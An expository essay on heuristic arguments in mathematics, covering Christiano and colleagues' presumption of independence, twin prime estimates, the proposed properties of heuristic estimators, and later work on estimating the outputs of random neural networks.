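Mathematicians often defend a single estimate with an argument that falls short of a proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu look for precise rules for such arguments, many of which assume independence by default. If we have probabilities for A and B but know nothing about how they are related, we estimate the probability of "A and B" as P(A) × P(B), and we revise the estimate if someone points out a connection. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists earlier heuristic arguments, including one that Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam gave for Fermat's last theorem in 1971, more than 20 years before anyone proved it.

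By the prime number theorem, a random n near one million is prime with probability about 1/ln(1,000,000), or 0.0724, and the same is true of n+2. If we treat the two as independent, the chance that both are prime is 0.0724², or about 0.0052.

But n and n+2 are either both odd or both even. If their parities were independent, both would be odd a quarter of the time. They are actually both odd half the time, so we should double the estimate. Independence would also give a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that neither is divisible by 3. The actual probability is 1/3, because n must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so we multiply by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. For any larger prime p, the same reasoning gives a factor of p(p−2)/(p−1)².

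| Divisibility taken into account | Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.0052 |
| By 2 | 2 | 0.0105 |
| By 3 as well | 3/4 | 0.0079 |
| By 5 as well | 15/16 | 0.0074 |
| By 7 as well | 35/36 | 0.0072 |
| By all primes | | 0.0069 |

The factors multiply to about 1.32. Nobody has proved that 0.0069 is right, but the general formula behind it agrees with actual counts of twin primes.

The method can also assess a single pair. For 1,000,037 and 1,000,039, we can quickly check that neither is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The shares of pairs that pass these checks are 1/2, 1/3, 3/5 and 5/7 respectively. Dividing 0.0069 by all four gives about 0.097. Both numbers are prime, but 0.097 was a reasonable estimate for someone who had made only these checks. If that person had said 0.5, we could have objected that nothing they knew supported it, without waiting for their answers about other pairs.

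Some questions do not even suggest a natural sequence. One example is whether SHA-256, a function that turns any string into 256 bits, turns some 256-bit string into 256 zeros. This question is decidable, but nobody could ever check all 2^256 strings. Christiano and colleagues treat the output bits as independent and unbiased, which gives each string a 2^(−256) chance of producing all zeros. If the outputs of different strings are independent too, the chance that at least one string works is 1 − (1 − 2^(−256))^(2^256), or about 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63.

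### What such an estimate leaves out

The same method can go badly wrong for consecutive numbers. One of n and n+1 is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair in which both are prime. Yet for pairs near one million, the method again starts from a probability of 0.0052 that both are prime. If we treat all such pairs as independent, it gives probability 1 to the claim that infinitely many of them contain two primes.

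Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two reasons an estimate may be wrong. The number of twin primes in a short range may be high or low by chance, or someone may later notice a connection that changes the whole calculation. The method's probabilities account only for chance.

The method also gives the twin prime conjecture probability 1. A careful person would reserve some probability for a connection that nobody has noticed, but the method doesn't indicate how much. A logical inductor does not end up certain of the conjecture unless the theory proves it. So a heuristic estimate isn't yet a probability at which anyone should be willing to bet.

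A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. In the table, accounting only for divisibility by 2 moves the estimate from 0.0052 to 0.0105, which is further from 0.0069. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen even to an ideal reasoner. They add that someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find some.

### Heuristic estimators

To make this kind of reasoning precise, Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator by analogy with a proof checker. A proof checker takes a sentence and a supposed proof, and checks whether the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns a best guess, written G(Y | Π). For a sentence, Y is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, so the guess is a probability. The estimator has to take proper account of the arguments it receives, but it doesn't have to look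 for them.

They want an estimator to have these six properties:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimates are linear, so that G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π).
- If someone supplies a proof that Y is at least 0, the estimate of Y is at least 0, whatever other arguments are present.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or rearranging the arguments makes no difference.
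- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

They know of no estimator with all six properties, and they state the ones about irrelevance and independence only informally. But the properties apply to every estimate as soon as the estimator is given the arguments, with no allowance for mistakes on early days.

Christiano and colleagues give an example of a bad estimator, which takes the midpoint of the range allowed by the proofs found so far. For undecided sentences, this amounts to plain proof search with a default of 1/2. If A and B are hard and apparently unrelated, it gives 1/2 to each of "A and B", "A and not B", "B and not A" and "neither A nor B". These probabilities add up to 2, but linearity requires them to add up to 1. We can see this fault in a single day's estimates, and the presumption of independence suggests a better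 answer of 1/4 for each.

Extending that presumption to more complicated cases is hard. Christiano and colleagues suggest practising on circuits, which combine random input bits using operations such as "and" and "or". The simplest method treats the inputs to every operation as independent. On one small circuit with three input bits, it gives a chance of 30/64, or about 0.47, that the output is 1. The true chance is 1/4, and the estimate is wrong because two of the intermediate values depend on the same input. They also tried a method that tracks chosen connections between values, but its estimates are often below 0 or above 1.

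A good estimator must also resist spurious arguments. For example, number theorists often treat the primes as a random set that includes each number n with probability 1/ln n. To allow for corrections, we might let people prove any fact about the primes and then treat the primes as a random set for which that fact holds. But someone could then reach any conclusion they liked by choosing which fact to prove.

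Christiano and colleagues propose testing an estimator on informal arguments that seem sound. The estimator should accept a formal version of each argument and give roughly the same answer when someone adds misleading arguments. They would hold back some of the cases, because a programmer could write the answers to any finite list into an otherwise useless estimator. The example of the ruined day showed the reverse problem, since a logical inductor can be wrong in finitely many places and still qualify.

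### Errors that one could have predicted

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In its example, the quantity to estimate is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Before any digit is proved, each is taken to be 4.5 on average, so the estimate for all 20 is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the next is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 proofs, the estimate is 78, which is correct.

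They express the principle through two conditions. Iterated estimation requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever the arguments in Π′ are all in Π too. Before the estimator has received the proof about √101, its estimate of what it will answer afterwards should be 90, the same as its estimate of Y. If it expected to answer 95, it should answer 95 already.

The other condition, error orthogonality, requires that

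G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

whenever the arguments in Π₁ and Π₂ are all in Π. Roughly, the error in estimating Y should not be related to the estimate of any other quantity X that uses only arguments already taken into account.

Let X be the sixth digit of √101, and imagine an estimator that reads the proof about √101 and changes its estimate of X to 5, but leaves its estimate of Y at 90. It satisfies iterated estimation, because it expected its estimate of Y to be 90. But it could have known in advance that this estimate would tend to be too low if X turned out high and too high if X turned out low. Error orthogonality rules this out, because it requires the average product of the error in Y and the digit X to be 0, and for a random digit that average is 8.25. Linearity would also rule out this mistake, because Y is a sum that includes X, but error orthogonality also applies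 when the connection between X and Y is less direct.

A weakness of both conditions is that they concern the estimator's estimates of its own output. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by making the program recognize questions of this form and copy the required answer, without improving any other estimate. The conditions also help little in designing an estimator, because even their simplest consequences involve the estimator's own code.

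Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version that does not refer to itself, which they call accuracy. It requires the estimator's errors to average zero over a stated distribution of quantities, and to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. They tested this on two problems:

- One was to estimate the average product of several related random quantities that follow bell curves. They proved that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. No efficient method is known for such problems.
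- The other was the permanent of a square table of numbers. To compute it, one picks an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for all possible choices. An accurate estimator sometimes gave negative answers for tables with only positive entries, although the permanent of such a table is always positive. A more natural estimator avoided this but was not accurate.

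They concluded that this approach is unlikely to succeed. Even if it succeeded, accuracy is measured by averages, such as average squared error, so it would not show whether a particular estimate is good.

### Narrower problems in 2025 and 2026

Later work has made progress on narrower problems. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, before training, when their internal numbers are still random. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. The paper instead calculates an estimate from the network's structure, and reports that this is substantially more efficient in theory and in experiments.

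Avoiding random samples matters most for rare events. Christiano and colleagues (2022) point out that distinguishing a probability of 2^(−256) from one of 2^(−512) would take about 2^256 samples, whereas an argument about a circuit's structure can sometimes do so quickly. In 2025, Wu and Hilton compared structure-based and other methods for estimating very small probabilities, and Neyman and colleagues conjectured that structure-based methods can always do at least as well as any other kind. The result for random networks fits the conjecture, but these networks are an especially orderly case, and the method provides no way to weigh arguments about an arbitrary mathematical sentence.

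### Objecting to a single 0.99

Logical inductors and heuristic estimators respond differently to a new argument. A logical inductor would not revise its probability for the twin prime conjecture just because someone had found the argument from independence. It would trust such arguments only after they had predicted well in other cases. Christiano and colleagues think that people work in much the same way, since we trust the presumption of independence partly because it has often worked. They suggest that theories of learning from experience could help clarify how to judge a proposed estimator, although such theories are not estimators themselves.

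Now suppose that someone gives 0.99, for no reason and on one occasion only, to "the 10^100th digit of π is a 9".

| Standard | Does it rule out this 0.99? |
|---|---|
| Full coherence | Yes, but it also rules out 1/10 |
| Hacking's rule | Only if it clashes with the person's other probabilities |
| Benford test, logical induction | No, because finitely many mistakes never matter |
| Lowest average squared error | No, because one answer among a great many barely affects the average |
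| Heuristic estimation | It should, but nobody has a suitable estimator |

The last row depends on more than the six properties. Someone who gives 0.99 to a 9 and spreads the other 0.01 over the remaining digits satisfies linearity, and the presumption of independence doesn't apply when there is only one digit. To get 1/10, we also need the judgment that, without further information, all ten digits are equally likely. Christiano and colleagues rely on the same judgment in their example with square roots, and they note that an estimator would probably need a short argument to reach 4.5. Nobody has yet turned the obvious objection, that the person has no argument for 0.99, into a general rule.

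A defender of logical induction could instead ask how the person arrived at 0.99, since a trader could exploit a method that gave the same answer at one remote position after another. But the method can't be inferred from a single number, and the person can reply that they would give 1/10 for every other digit.
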